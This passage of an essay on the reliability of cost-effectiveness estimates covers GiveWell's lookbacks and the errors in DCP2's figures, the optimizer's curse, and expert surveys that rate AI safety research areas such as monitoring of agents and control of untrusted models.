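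The glasses show how the calculation works. DIV spent $430,000 on them. In a trial, they raised tea pickers' productivity by 22%, and Kremer assumed half that gain for other users. The project later distributed 6.8 million pairs in 43 countries. Because DIV had supplied 5% of the money invested in the innovation, Kremer credited it with 5% of the benefits, or $31.8 million after costs, which is about $74 per dollar of the grant. The road safety stickers, which went into more than 40,000 Kenyan minibuses, returned about $13 per dollar, so even two of the winners differed by a factor of almost 6.

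Duflo and Kremer (2023) conclude that, as in venture capital, a few "superstar" innovations account for most of the benefits. The dollar figures alone can't prove this, because the study valued only five projects and counted the rest as zero. That is a sensible way to find a minimum return, but it may exaggerate how concentrated the benefits are. The number of people reached is better evidence. Nine of the 41 projects reached more than a million people each.

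In October 2025 Kremer presented a preliminary update at an event recorded in Center for Global Development's *Scaling Evidence-Based Policy Innovation* (2025). Using data to 2024 and projections to 2030, he reported that the projects that spread without much help from the rest of USAID returned about $39 for each dollar spent on the whole portfolio. A deworming programme in India, which grew through DIV's influence on the wider agency, reached far more people than the other projects. Its estimated benefits are also far larger, though people dispute how much good deworming does.

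Research can also have high average returns. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) estimates that innovation across the economy produces benefits worth many times its cost, even under conservative assumptions. If a few projects produce most of those benefits, someone who picks projects at random will usually be disappointed by any one of them but may still do well overall. Random picking would then be harder to beat than the typical project would suggest.

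### Picking winners in advance

All these returns became known only after some projects had succeeded. A funder has to choose beforehand, when the options may have looked much more alike. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a lottery in which a thousand people buy tickets and one wins. Afterwards, one ticket is worth a fortune and the others nothing, though all were worth the same beforehand because each had the same chance of winning.

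An agenda's true value is its expected value before the outcome is known. Luck then multiplies that value or reduces it to nothing, much as an evaluator's error multiplies an estimate, so projects with equal true values can have very unequal outcomes. For example, DIV's nine successes could have come from 41 projects that each had the same 22% chance of reaching a million people.

The smallpox campaign is another example. Ord puts the cost of eradicating the disease at less than $15 per life saved, cheaper than anything in DCP2. But as 80,000 Hours points out, the campaign might have failed. If the planners had given it a one in five chance of success, they would have expected to pay about $75 per life saved.

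DIV's sorting of projects into pilot grants and larger grants for testing did little to separate the most successful projects from the rest. Of the pilot grants, 17% led to projects that reached a million people, compared with 25% of the larger grants, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. Per dollar, the two kinds of grant reached almost the same number of people. This comparison covers only projects that passed DIV's review, so we can't use it to judge whether the review kept out worse ones.

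The Center for Global Development reports that projects were more likely to spread if they cost little per person, built on established evidence, involved an academic researcher or used an existing distribution network. But Kremer's team found these traits by looking back at a few dozen projects. Among many possible traits, a few will match the winners by luck, so a funder should expect these traits to predict the success of future projects less well.

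Large differences in true value can also be hard to see in the results. Suppose a fund supports 100 projects, and success would be equally valuable for each. Ten have a 5% chance of success and the other ninety about 0.56%. Each of the ten is worth nine times as much as each of the others and five times the average. Yet the fund should expect only one success, which is equally likely to come from either group. Someone studying that success would learn little about which projects had been more likely to succeed.

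### Agendas that do harm

The worst option considered so far achieves nothing, but some options do harm. About 70 of the 370 US social policies in 80,000 Hours' collection, or 19%, did more harm than good. The average harmful policy did $8 of damage per dollar spent, and the worst 2.5% did about $140. Including the harmful policies lowers the mean benefit from $22 to about $16 per dollar, so a random pick is worth about a quarter less and careful selection improves on it by more.

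Harmful programmes were rare in the health data, possibly because researchers seldom pay for a trial of something they don't expect to help. If so, the lists understate how often well-meant programmes do harm.

Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, argue that the reasons for expecting a few enormous successes are also reasons for expecting a few enormous failures. The multiplication argument is an example. A method that works does more good when more companies adopt it and when they use it on more powerful systems, but the same two factors multiply the damage if the method has a hidden flaw or gives developers false confidence.

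Control research could help or do harm. One critic expects it to do harm by preventing incidents that would serve as early warnings. Supporters and critics can agree that its effect is larger if more companies adopt it. An evaluator who judges the size of that effect correctly but mistakes harm for benefit could therefore rank one of the most harmful agendas at the top.

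## What happened when global health estimates were checked

Funders rarely use better evidence to recalculate an old estimate in public. The most detailed examples come from GiveWell, which closely examined one of DCP2's estimates in 2011. Since 2025 it has also published *lookbacks*, reviews that compare what it expected from a past grant with what it now believes the grant achieved.

GiveWell expresses the good a programme does per dollar as a multiple of a benchmark, the good a dollar does when the charity GiveDirectly gives it to a poor household. The table lists the main re-estimates, each in the measure that allows the cleanest comparison.

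| Programme | First figure | Later figure | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming in DCP2, with errors corrected | $3.41 per DALY | $326.43 per DALY | 96 times worse | Five calculation errors |
| Deworming in DCP2, against GiveWell's own estimate | $3.41 per DALY | $30 to $80 per DALY | 9 to 23 times worse | The same errors, partly offset by lasting benefits and lower costs |
| Schistosomiasis treatment in DCP2 | $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY | $336 to $692 per DALY | 100 times worse | Misplaced decimal point |
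| Bednets in DCP2 | 90 DALYs per $1,000 | about 6 | 15 times worse | Inaccurate first estimate, best opportunities taken |
| Vitamin A in Nigeria | 2,200 deaths averted | 450 | 5 times worse | Less deficiency, more children covered anyway |
| Chlorine dispensers in East Africa and Malawi | 5 million users | 2 million | 2.5 times worse | Inflated monitoring data |
| Bednets in the Democratic Republic of Congo | about 25% fewer child deaths | about 25% | none | |
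| Pneumonia treatment in Tanzania | no single figure | no single figure | little | |
| Vaccination incentives in Nigeria | 4,300 deaths averted | 7,900 | 1.8 times better | Cost per child halved |
| Cash transfers | 1 times the benchmark | 3 to 4 times | 3 to 4 times better | New review of the evidence |

### Deworming

DCP2 ranked treatment for worms that spread through soil as its second most cost-effective programme, after hygiene promotion. In *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, GiveWell says its staff doubted DCP2's figure of $3.41 per DALY, partly because another study had estimated $280. They corresponded with six scholars over several months before getting the spreadsheet behind the $3.41 figure.

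The spreadsheet multiplied the estimated number of children with each symptom by the symptom's severity, then compared the total with the cost of treatment. Nearly all of the benefit came from one symptom, a cognitive impairment caused by roundworm, and three errors inflated that benefit.

The author took the number of children with the impairment from a table that listed children at risk of it, only about 5% of whom develop it. That made the problem look 20 times as common as it was. The author also applied the table's figure for a million children of a certain age to a group of 208,530, which exaggerated the problem about fivefold again. Finally, the published severity weights for two roundworm symptoms were swapped. An impairment that lowers IQ by 5 to 10 points had a weight of 0.463, not far below the 0.6 for blindness, when the correct weight was 0.024.

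Together these errors made this one symptom look about 1,850 times as harmful as it should have. The whole estimate was off by a factor of only 96, because the other symptoms were less exaggerated and one of them, intestinal blockage, deserved the higher weight.

Comparing the estimate with another published figure would have exposed the problem. If 22% of Latin American schoolchildren had an impairment that severe, they would have lost about 11 million DALYs a year to roundworm, but the official estimate for that group was 31,000. The DCP2 chapter had 18 authors, but GiveWell concluded that no independent specialist had gone through the calculation.

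DCP2 had also left out lasting effects of infection, and including them lowered the corrected cost from $326 to $138 per DALY. A GiveWell volunteer separately estimated $83, mainly by using a lower cost per child. GiveWell's own best estimate for deworming was $30 to $80. In DALYs per $1,000, the unit of DCP2's overall list, the correction took deworming from 293 to 3, below the list's median of 5. GiveWell's best estimate raised it to between 13 and 33, close to the list's mean of 23.

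GiveWell had already found a simpler mistake in DCP2's figure for schistosomiasis, another worm disease. A misplaced decimal point had turned $336 to $692 per DALY into $3.36 to $6.92. The volunteer's estimate for the same treatment was $28 to $70, well below the intended figure, largely because newer research rated the disease as several times more disabling. By that estimate, the printed figure was about ten times too low and the intended one about ten times too high.

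People still disagree about deworming. GiveWell came to value it mainly for raising children's incomes later in life rather than for improving their health. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effect on happiness, pointed out that GiveWell assumed a constant income gain for 40 years, while in the main study the gain shrank by about 12% a year. A decline at that rate would cut the total benefit by 60%. GiveWell replied that the data were too noisy to establish a trend and that it had already discounted the study's results heavily. According to 80,000 Hours, deworming was about as cost-effective as bednets in GiveWell's 2022 model, and roughly a tenth as cost-effective as DCP2 had estimated. But GiveWell's figure came mostly from a benefit that DCP2 hadn't included.

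### Bednets

Insecticide-treated bednets ranked eighth in DCP2, at 90 DALYs averted per $1,000. In GiveWell's 2022 figures, saving a life with bednets cost just under $5,000 in some countries. At 80,000 Hours' rate of 30 DALYs per life saved, that is about 6 DALYs per $1,000, a fifteenth of the original estimate and barely above DCP2's median programme.

Even so, GiveWell still recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, more than ten years after first choosing it. A programme can lose more than 90% of its estimated value and remain among the best available if the others were overrated too. DCP2's list was therefore more useful for finding good programmes than for estimating how good they were.

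### GiveWell's reviews of its own grants

GiveWell picked its first two lookbacks because the grants were large or otherwise important, enough time had passed to see results, and the findings could inform upcoming decisions, according to its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*. One reviewed a $7.5 million grant in 2021 for the charity Helen Keller Intl to expand its vitamin A supplement programme for young children into five more Nigerian states. GiveWell had estimated that the programme was about 24 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, using a single figure for the whole country. It now puts Taraba at 11 times, Adamawa at 8, Akwa Ibom and Ebonyi at 3, and Ekiti at 2. Its minimum for such a programme is 8 times, so it would now fund only Taraba and Adamawa.

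Helen Keller delivered about 11 million supplements in the first two years, as planned. GiveWell's estimate of the deaths averted in that time still fell from 2,200 to 450, mainly because GiveWell revised two inputs. It had assumed that 25% of Nigerian children were deficient in vitamin A, based on an international model, and lowered this to 14% after a national survey. It had also guessed that 5% of children would get supplements without the programme, and now thinks the figure is about 45%. Each change alone cuts the national estimate by about 45%, so together they cut it by about 70%. The new deficiency rate is uncertain, because the survey measured deficiency in two ways that gave very different results.

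Ebonyi may be an example of the optimizer's curse. Helen Keller chose the other four states using indicators such as malnutrition and child deaths, but chose Ebonyi partly because GiveWell's early estimate for it was high. GiveWell later lowered that estimate to 3 times the benchmark and decided to stop funding the work there. One state is weak evidence, especially since the estimates for the others also fell, but GiveWell now names the optimizer's curse as a risk when it uses noisy local data to choose states.

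GiveWell noted in a 2026 update that vitamin A supplements reduced deaths by 19% on average in trials, but it expects a reduction of only 1% to 11% in the places it models today. It still rates its latest grant to Helen Keller Intl at 25 times the benchmark, because it now directs money to the locations that look most promising. If the estimates for those locations are noisy, choosing the most promising ones will have inflated the new figure too.

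In the other early lookback, the estimate rose. New Incentives pays small sums to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring children to be vaccinated. GiveWell first estimated that its $17 million grant was 11 times as cost-effective as the benchmark and now estimates 25 times. According to GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025), the cost per child enrolled was $18 instead of the expected $38, partly because the programme grew and partly because Nigeria's currency lost value. GiveWell also raised its estimate of an unvaccinated child's risk of dying from a preventable disease from 4.4% to 6.1%. But it now thinks 76% of the children would have been vaccinated anyway, up from 67%, so a smaller share could benefit.

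GiveWell had made 21 forecasts about this grant and got 8 right. In the first version of the lookback, from July 2025, it estimated that all its grants to New Incentives had together averted about 27,000 deaths. Less than two weeks later it found a mistake in the calculation and raised the figure to 45,000.

#### Dispensers that fewer people used

The largest of these grants, about $65 million in 2022, paid for chlorine dispensers at rural water points in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. People turn a valve to add chlorine to a container before filling it with water. GiveWell had already come to view chlorination more favourably because a pooled analysis of several trials had found a larger reduction in child deaths than a drop in diarrhoea alone would explain.

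Evidence Action, the charity running the programme, installed slightly more dispensers than planned and spent less than budgeted. But a separate study in Kenya found less chlorine in people's water than the charity's monitoring had shown. Evidence Action then surveyed 69 Kenyan villages and estimated that about 40% fewer people used the dispensers than it had believed. GiveWell's September 2025 *Lookback* on the grant assumed a smaller shortfall of 25% in Uganda and Malawi and lowered the overall estimate from 7 times the benchmark to 5. The estimate for Malawi, originally the highest at 8 to 9 times, fell the most, while the estimate for Kenya, originally the lowest, stayed at 4.

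Independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi then showed that the 2025 lookback had still been too optimistic. According to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* (2026), about 2 million people used the dispensers, not 5 million, and GiveWell decided not to renew the grant in either country. If benefits are proportional to the number of users, the original estimate of 7 times the benchmark should have been about 3 times.

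Evidence Action's own staff had chosen which households to visit and measured chlorine by matching the colour of a water sample to a wheel, so they could read the level as too high. Julie Faller, a programme director at GiveWell, explains in its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that three or four such biases multiplied into a large error. They all pushed the figure up, so they couldn't cancel out.

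#### Grants that met expectations

In 2023, GiveWell gave the Against Malaria Foundation $17.5 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo, estimating that the grant would be about 15 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. For the lookback, researchers used the charity's monitoring data, a national health survey and a new survey that GiveWell had commissioned. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* (2026) explains that because net campaigns reach provinces at different times, the researchers could also compare children born before and after a local campaign. From this comparison, they estimated that nets reduced the risk of death by about a quarter, close to what GiveWell had assumed. GiveWell concluded that the grant was about as cost-effective as expected, or slightly better.

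This is the strongest of the five checks because researchers measured deaths instead of just updating a model's inputs. Bednets lost most of their estimated value between DCP2 and GiveWell's 2022 model, but GiveWell's later estimate held up. By then, GiveWell had been studying the programme for more than a decade.

GiveWell also reviewed about $13 million in grants to Results for Development, which helped Tanzania's government supply health facilities with amoxicillin, a drug for childhood pneumonia. The share of facilities with the drug in stock rose from about 50% to about 90%. Because the government wanted to expand supply anyway, the reviewers compared amoxicillin with medicines the programme hadn't targeted, and found that stocks of those also rose, but more slowly. GiveWell judged the programme about as cost-effective as first modelled, though with less confidence than in the other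 cases.

If we treat changes in deaths averted or users as changes in value and count the last two grants as exactly right, these five grants imply an error factor of about 2.4. The true factor is probably larger, because most lookbacks recheck only some of the inputs. In the New Incentives lookback, for example, GiveWell had new data on costs and enrolment but still relied on a trial from 2017 to 2020 for the programme's effect on vaccination. GiveWell had also studied these programmes closely before funding them, so a quick estimate of an unfamiliar programme is likely to be further off.

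### What a rising benchmark does

In 2024 GiveWell re-evaluated GiveDirectly's cash transfers and concluded that they were three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. It kept the old benchmark for the time being so that it could still compare multiples from different years. If it had raised the benchmark to match, every other programme's multiple would have fallen by the same factor. New Incentives' multiple would have fallen from 25 to between 6 and 8, even though its programme would have saved the same number of lives.

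Changing the benchmark affects how vitamin A and vaccination compare with cash, but not how they compare with each other. On the old scale, cash now rates 3 to 4, which puts it ahead of vitamin A in Ekiti and about level with it in Akwa Ibom and Ebonyi, even though GiveWell once thought vitamin A was 24 times better than cash.

The minimum multiple that GiveWell requires for a grant can also change without new evidence about a programme. When it funded the dispensers in 2022, it was considering grants at 5 to 8 times the benchmark. By September 2025 it required about 10 times, because it had raised less money than it expected relative to the opportunities available. The dispensers would have fallen below the new threshold even if the original estimate of 7 had been right.

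Selection may also explain why the estimate for cash rose. Just as programmes with high estimates tend to be overrated, those with low estimates tend to be underrated, and cash was near the bottom of the programmes GiveWell was comparing. Evaluators seldom go back to an option with a low rating, but GiveWell had a reason to study cash because it was the benchmark for all the others.

### How well one study predicts the next

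An estimate can also be wrong because the same programme has different effects in different places. Eva Vivalt, whose data on effect sizes Hanson used to question the heavy tail, tested how well earlier studies of a type of programme predict the result of the next one. 80,000 Hours quotes Vivalt's finding that the median prediction was off by 99%. For example, if earlier trials of an education programme found an average gain of 0.5 standard deviations in test scores, the next trial's result has only an even chance of falling between 0 and 1. The average error was 0.18 standard deviations, larger than the average effect of 0.12.

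Part of that gap comes from chance in the new study, so the true effects vary less than the results do. But effect size is only one input to cost-effectiveness. The estimate for New Incentives changed mainly because of its costs, and the estimate for vitamin A mainly because of how many children needed the supplements and would have gone without them. A funder who relies on one trial therefore faces errors in those inputs as well as the errors Vivalt measured.

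### Two funders estimating the same grants

Lookbacks take years, but two teams can learn something about their errors sooner by independently estimating the same grants. GiveWell and Coefficient Giving tried this in 2022 and 2025, each assessing a sample of the other's global health and development grants.

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the two organisations nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates averaged 1.11 times GiveWell's, almost the same ratio as in 2022. The organisations disagreed more about Coefficient Giving's own grants, for which its estimates were 1.27 times GiveWell's in 2022 and about 3 times in 2025, though the 2025 comparison involved different grants and researchers.

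Coefficient Giving funds more policy work and research than GiveWell does, and evaluators of such work have to guess its chance of success and how long the benefits will last. GiveWell is more sceptical of these guesses and mostly funds programmes that deliver health services directly and have trials to support them.

Selection may also contribute, since each funder picks grants that look good by its own estimates. Suppose Coefficient Giving's methods give figures *g* times as high as GiveWell's for any grant, and each funder overrates the grants it picked by a factor of *s*. The ratio is then *g*/*s* = 1.11 for GiveWell's grants and *g* × *s* = 3 for Coefficient Giving's, so *g* is about 1.8 and *s* is about 1.6. The factors are unlikely to be this uniform, because errors are probably larger for speculative grants. Still, the example shows that part of a threefold disagreement could come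 from each funder overrating its own picks. Coefficient Giving suspects a mild bias toward its in-house work.

Two teams can agree and both be wrong. If both had used Evidence Action's monitoring data, both would have overrated the dispensers. Disagreement is more informative, because when two estimates differ threefold, at least one must be off by a factor of 1.7 or more.

Coefficient Giving responded by weighting both organisations' views equally. It now multiplies GiveWell's figures by 1.6, instead of 1.18, to compare them with its own. That made GiveWell's recommendations look considerably better next to Coefficient Giving's own grants, and helped persuade Coefficient Giving to set aside the $175 million for 2026.

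### Why the estimates fell

A funder deciding how much to discount new estimates has to separate the original errors in old estimates from changes that happened later.

Arithmetic errors are the clearest case, because a second person can find them without fieldwork and their size doesn't depend on how hard the programme is to evaluate. The estimate for deworming was off by a factor of about a hundred, even though it had many expert authors and there were trials supporting the treatment. Faulty data take more effort to find. GiveWell needed a national survey to revise the rate of vitamin A deficiency, and household surveys to count the people who used the dispensers.

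Selection explains why the errors at the top of a list are mostly overestimates. Deworming ranked second in DCP2 largely because its errors were in its favour. If similar mistakes had made it look a hundred times worse than it was, it would have ranked near the bottom and GiveWell would have had little reason to request the spreadsheet. The researchers 80,000 Hours consulted thought estimates for the better programmes should be divided by at least two for this reason, and possibly by ten or more.

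In other cases, conditions changed after the estimate. Nigeria's currency fell, which made vaccination incentives cheaper. The pandemic delayed the pneumonia programme in Tanzania and added about $1 million to its cost. GiveWell doesn't think it could have predicted that, but thinks it should have foreseen that a presidential election would delay the rollout of a malaria vaccine in Kenya. So an evaluator can anticipate some of these changes, and the changes can raise an estimate as well as lower it.

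When a programme's best opportunities run out, the value of the next dollar falls even if the first estimate was correct. Once funders have supplied nets where malaria is worst, the remaining places offer less benefit. 80,000 Hours thinks this explains some of the fall in the bednet figure but that errors in the original estimate explain most of it. Nobody has measured how much each contributed. The fifteenfold drop therefore overstates the error a funder should expect in a new estimate.

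Value judgements also change the figures. If each life saved counted as 50 DALYs instead of 30, bednets would avert 10 DALYs per $1,000, and the drop from DCP2's estimate would be ninefold instead of fifteenfold. The volunteer's estimate used severity weights for schistosomiasis about four to ten times those in DCP2. Other judgements matter less. Coefficient Giving values health 25% more highly, relative to income, than GiveWell does. When it learned that health accounted for 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, rather than 50%, its conversion between the two organisations' units changed by only about 6%.

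### Why checks on top picks aren't enough

The table doesn't give the error factor of cost-effectiveness estimates in general, because nearly all the programmes in it had either ranked near the top of a list or won a grant. How far the estimate for such a programme falls when checked depends on the size of the errors, how many options the programme beat, and how much the options' true cost-effectiveness differed.

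If an evaluator with an error factor of 3 picks the programme with the highest estimate from a hundred equally good ones, we should expect it to turn out about 15 times less effective than estimated. We should expect about the same fall if an evaluator with an error factor of 10 picks from only five. We can't tell from the fall alone which happened. If the programmes differed greatly in true value, the same fall would point to still larger errors.

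Checks on top picks also miss almost every underestimate. A programme that looks mediocre because someone overstated its cost tenfold gets no funding, so nobody writes a lookback on it. As a result, evaluators look more consistently optimistic than they are.

To avoid both problems, someone could pick 20 of DCP2's programmes at random and ask teams who hadn't seen the original figures to estimate them again from fresh data. The average ratio of old to new estimates, on a logarithmic scale, would show whether the list as a whole was too optimistic. The spread of the ratios would show how large the errors were, and comparing the old and new rankings would show how much of the difference between programmes was real.

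A sample of 20 programmes would be enough for a useful estimate of the error factor. If the true factor were 5 and the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimate would usually fall between about 4 and 6.5. The sample could easily miss rare blunders, though. If 2% of estimates contained a hundredfold mistake, a sample of 20 would include none of them two times out of three. It would therefore make sense to check the top programmes too, but to keep their results separate when calculating the error factor.

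The new estimates would contain errors too. GiveWell and its volunteer produced figures for deworming that ranged from $30 to $326 per DALY, depending on which benefits, costs and diseases they included. If the old and new estimates each have an independent error factor of 3, their ratio will typically be off by a factor of about 4.7. Attributing the whole difference to the old estimates would overstate their errors. To avoid this, two teams could estimate some of the programmes separately, which would show how noisy the new figures were.

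GiveWell now publishes forecasts with all its grants, so outsiders will eventually be able to score the complete set rather than a selected few. The set will still exclude programmes that GiveWell rejected. New Incentives was nearly rejected. Alex Cohen, who leads the lookbacks, recalls in GiveWell's webinar that the first estimate was close to the minimum for funding. If GiveWell had rejected the programme, it would probably never have learned that its estimate was too low by half.

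## How uncertain the estimates for alignment agendas are

GiveWell's five reviewed grants implied an error factor of about 2.4, and GiveWell had studied those programmes closely before funding them. Alignment has no comparable record, because nobody can count the catastrophes that an agenda prevented. But evaluators can compare their estimates, as GiveWell and Coefficient Giving did, and the gaps between them give some idea of how large the errors are.

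Some estimates come from explicit models, which multiply factors such as M × S × U × H. Others are elicited judgements, in which people rate or compare options directly.

### Explicit models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, commissioned cost-effectiveness models of seven programmes meant to draw people into AI safety research. The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years. Each is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of inputs that fool AI models. An engineer's year counts a tenth as much as a scientist's, and a professor's year counts ten times as much as a scientist's.

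The lowest estimate was 4.7 research years per $1 million, for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students. The highest was 29,000, for a $5,200 social event at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Part of this 6,000-fold gap exists because the models count only technical safety research, while the fellowship had wider aims. The event also cost only about $15 per person, and the modellers assumed that attending would shift people's later research very slightly toward safety. In reply to a commenter, the modellers said they based that assumption on organisers' beliefs about what people would work on and CAIS's own ratings of how relevant each topic was.

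A funder ranking agendas wants to find out those ratings, but the models use them as inputs. CAIS rated research on trojans (hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model) ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and research on making models averse to seeking power a hundred times as relevant. The modellers acknowledged that two plausible sets of ratings could change a programme's estimated value by a factor of a thousand. If two estimates differ that much, at least one is off by a factor of about 32 or more.

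The value of research done now relative to research done later is also uncertain. The modellers assumed that research loses 20% of its value for each year of delay, so a year of work today is worth about six years of work done eight years from now, roughly when a current undergraduate would finish a PhD. Someone who thinks later research is more useful, because it can study more advanced systems, might instead add 20% per year, which would make a year of work today worth only 0.23 years of work done eight years from now. Switching between these views changes the value of training students, relative to supporting working researchers, by a factor of about 26.

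Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a model in 2023 to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk reduction. Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the software draws 150,000 random combinations and averages the results. When the model includes the distant future, the average for existential risk projects changes between positive and negative from one run to the next.

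The estimates swing partly because the default settings give a large AI project a 97.3% chance of having no effect, and a 30% chance of doing harm if it has any. The project therefore makes a difference in about 4,000 of the 150,000 draws and does harm in about 1,200 of those. The average depends mostly on whether it helped or hurt in the few draws where humanity goes on to settle the galaxy.

We can't turn these swings into an error factor, because they come from using too few draws, and the average settles after billions of them. That average could still be wrong, because the model assumes its inputs are independent. Rethink Priorities points out that if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest, the expected value could become hugely negative.

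*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) gives a quick estimate of how much GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance, reduces existential risk. It assumes a 12% chance that human-level AI arrives before 2030, a 30% chance that someone builds it in Britain, and a 90% chance that the builder is then DeepMind. It also assumes that GovAI raises the chance that things go well from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three chances by the five-point increase gives a reduction in existential risk of 0.16 percentage points. Sempere reports 0.081, apparently after multiplying by the initial 50% as well.

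Sempere then replaces the four numbers with ranges: 1% to 30%, 10% to 50%, 80% to 100%, and an increase of 0.1 to 10 points. He reports a result of 0.52 percentage points, about six times the first figure. But the averages of these ranges multiply to only about 0.05, so the decimal point seems to be in the wrong place. With both estimates corrected, the second is about a third of the first.

If each range covers 90% of the possibilities and the errors are independent, the product has an error factor of about 6. Most of that uncertainty comes from the last input, GovAI's effect on the chance of success. The error factor leaves out the possibility that the chain itself is wrong. One reader objected that GovAI's main contribution was probably building the field, which the calculation ignores.

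### One person, two methods

Sempere's paper mainly describes an experiment in which six researchers who knew the field estimated the relative value of nine grants related to AI safety. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had made the grants in 2018, and they included general support for research groups, a fellowship for PhD students and a series of policy seminars. The researchers judged the grants with about four years of hindsight, which should have made the task easier than judging new proposals.

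In the first method, participants compared pairs of grants and said how many times more valuable one was than the other. In the second, they sorted the grants into categories, compared each with a reference grant, and compared the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Both methods produced 90% intervals, ranges that should contain the right answer nine times out of ten. A participant's two intervals for the same grant often didn't overlap.

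Many of the intervals spanned only a factor of 10. If two intervals of that width don't overlap, their midpoints are more than a factor of 10 apart. If the intervals were accurate and their errors independent, that should happen about 2% of the time, and even less often when one person makes both estimates with the same knowledge. So the researchers were much less certain than their intervals implied.

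The error factor depends on how often the midpoints were that far apart. Each estimate would have an error factor of about 2.7 if it happened for a tenth of the pairs, and about 11 if it happened for half of them. Even these figures could be too low, because a mistake a researcher made in both methods wouldn't show up as a difference between the midpoints.

The participants then saw their two results side by side and gave a best guess. One assigned 71% of the total value to the grant for GovAI's research at Oxford, and several others also thought one grant was worth nearly as much as all the others combined, or more. The participants considered some grants almost worthless and disagreed about whether any had done harm.

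About a month after the first estimates, the group discussed the grants for an hour and revised its figures. The new intervals mostly overlapped. On a scale where all nine grants together were worth roughly 100, the widest interval for one grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and the narrowest from 48 to 90. Another interval for the same grant ran from −16 to 54, where negative values mean the grant was harmful. The remaining three began between 20 and 41 and ended between 124 and 233. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale differ by a typical factor of 2.4 if the interval with negative values is excluded, and by a factor of only 1.1 if the widest interval is excluded too.

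The participants disagreed far more about how uncertain they were. The interval from 48 to 90 implies an error factor of 1.2, and the one from 0.1 to 1,000 implies a factor of 16. Sempere thinks most of the intervals were too narrow, possibly because the instructions were unclear about whether to estimate a grant's actual value or its expected value. He considers the agreement after the discussion only weak evidence of accuracy, since group pressure could also have produced it. The participants had also all read the same briefing, which included some of Sempere's own opinions.

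### A survey of 53 experts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran a much larger exercise between December 2024 and March 2025 (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey*). It invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

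The first statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score is its average rating on the first statement multiplied by its average on the second, with a maximum of 25. The ranking covers the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both statements.

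| Area | Rank | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 6 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
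| Analysing features and circuits in neural networks | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| How training searches for good solutions | 76 | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The top three areas and the bottom four each had only three or four ratings per question. We would expect this if chance strongly influenced the ranking, because averages of fewer ratings vary more. If individual ratings typically differ from an area's true average by one point, an average of three ratings is typically off by about 0.6 points, and an average of sixteen by 0.25. The first and fifteenth areas are only one point apart on importance. Different people also rated different areas, so an area could rank higher or lower because its raters happened to be generous or strict.

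Experts nearly agreed about some areas. Sixteen experts rated work on detecting hidden capabilities, and their ratings had a standard deviation of about half a point on both questions. For verifiable and robust architectures, the standard deviation among the twelve raters was about 1.7 points. The maximum possible was 2.1, if half had answered 1 and half had answered 5. Experts were also sharply divided over the analysis of features and circuits, which is central to reverse engineering, one of the largest agendas by number of researchers.

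We can't convert these disagreements into an equivalent error factor, because the scale measures agreement rather than value. A standard deviation of 1.7 points would be a factor of about 6 if each point meant a threefold difference in value, and 50 if each point meant a tenfold difference. For the same reason, the scores don't show whether the best area is far better than the others. The top score is only 1.5 times the median, but an area a thousand times better than one that everybody rated 5 would also get a 5.

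The second question also favoured work that is cheap to advance. Raters gave access control, which limits who can reach a model and its interfaces, 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability with $10 million. A later exercise by the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, which drew on more than 20 experts, found a similar divide. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that the most cost-effective priorities were shared tools such as assessment protocols, while the most important ones tended to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research. A funder who wants to know the value of an extra dollar but asks about importance can therefore get the wrong ranking, even from experts who agree about an area.

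### How consistently reviewers judge research

Better evidence on reviewers comes from machine learning in general, where conference organisers have run experiments. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analysed the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed about 23%. Because the conference rejects most papers, these percentages make the process look more reliable than it is. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

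If the committees' scores followed bell curves, this much disagreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 between them. Only about half of the variation in each committee's scores then reflects something both committees saw. The rest is noise, so the errors are nearly as large as the differences the committees were trying to detect. If alignment reviewers were equally consistent on a logarithmic scale, their error factor would be about 8 for proposals whose true values had a spread factor of 10, and about 2.7 for a spread factor of 3.

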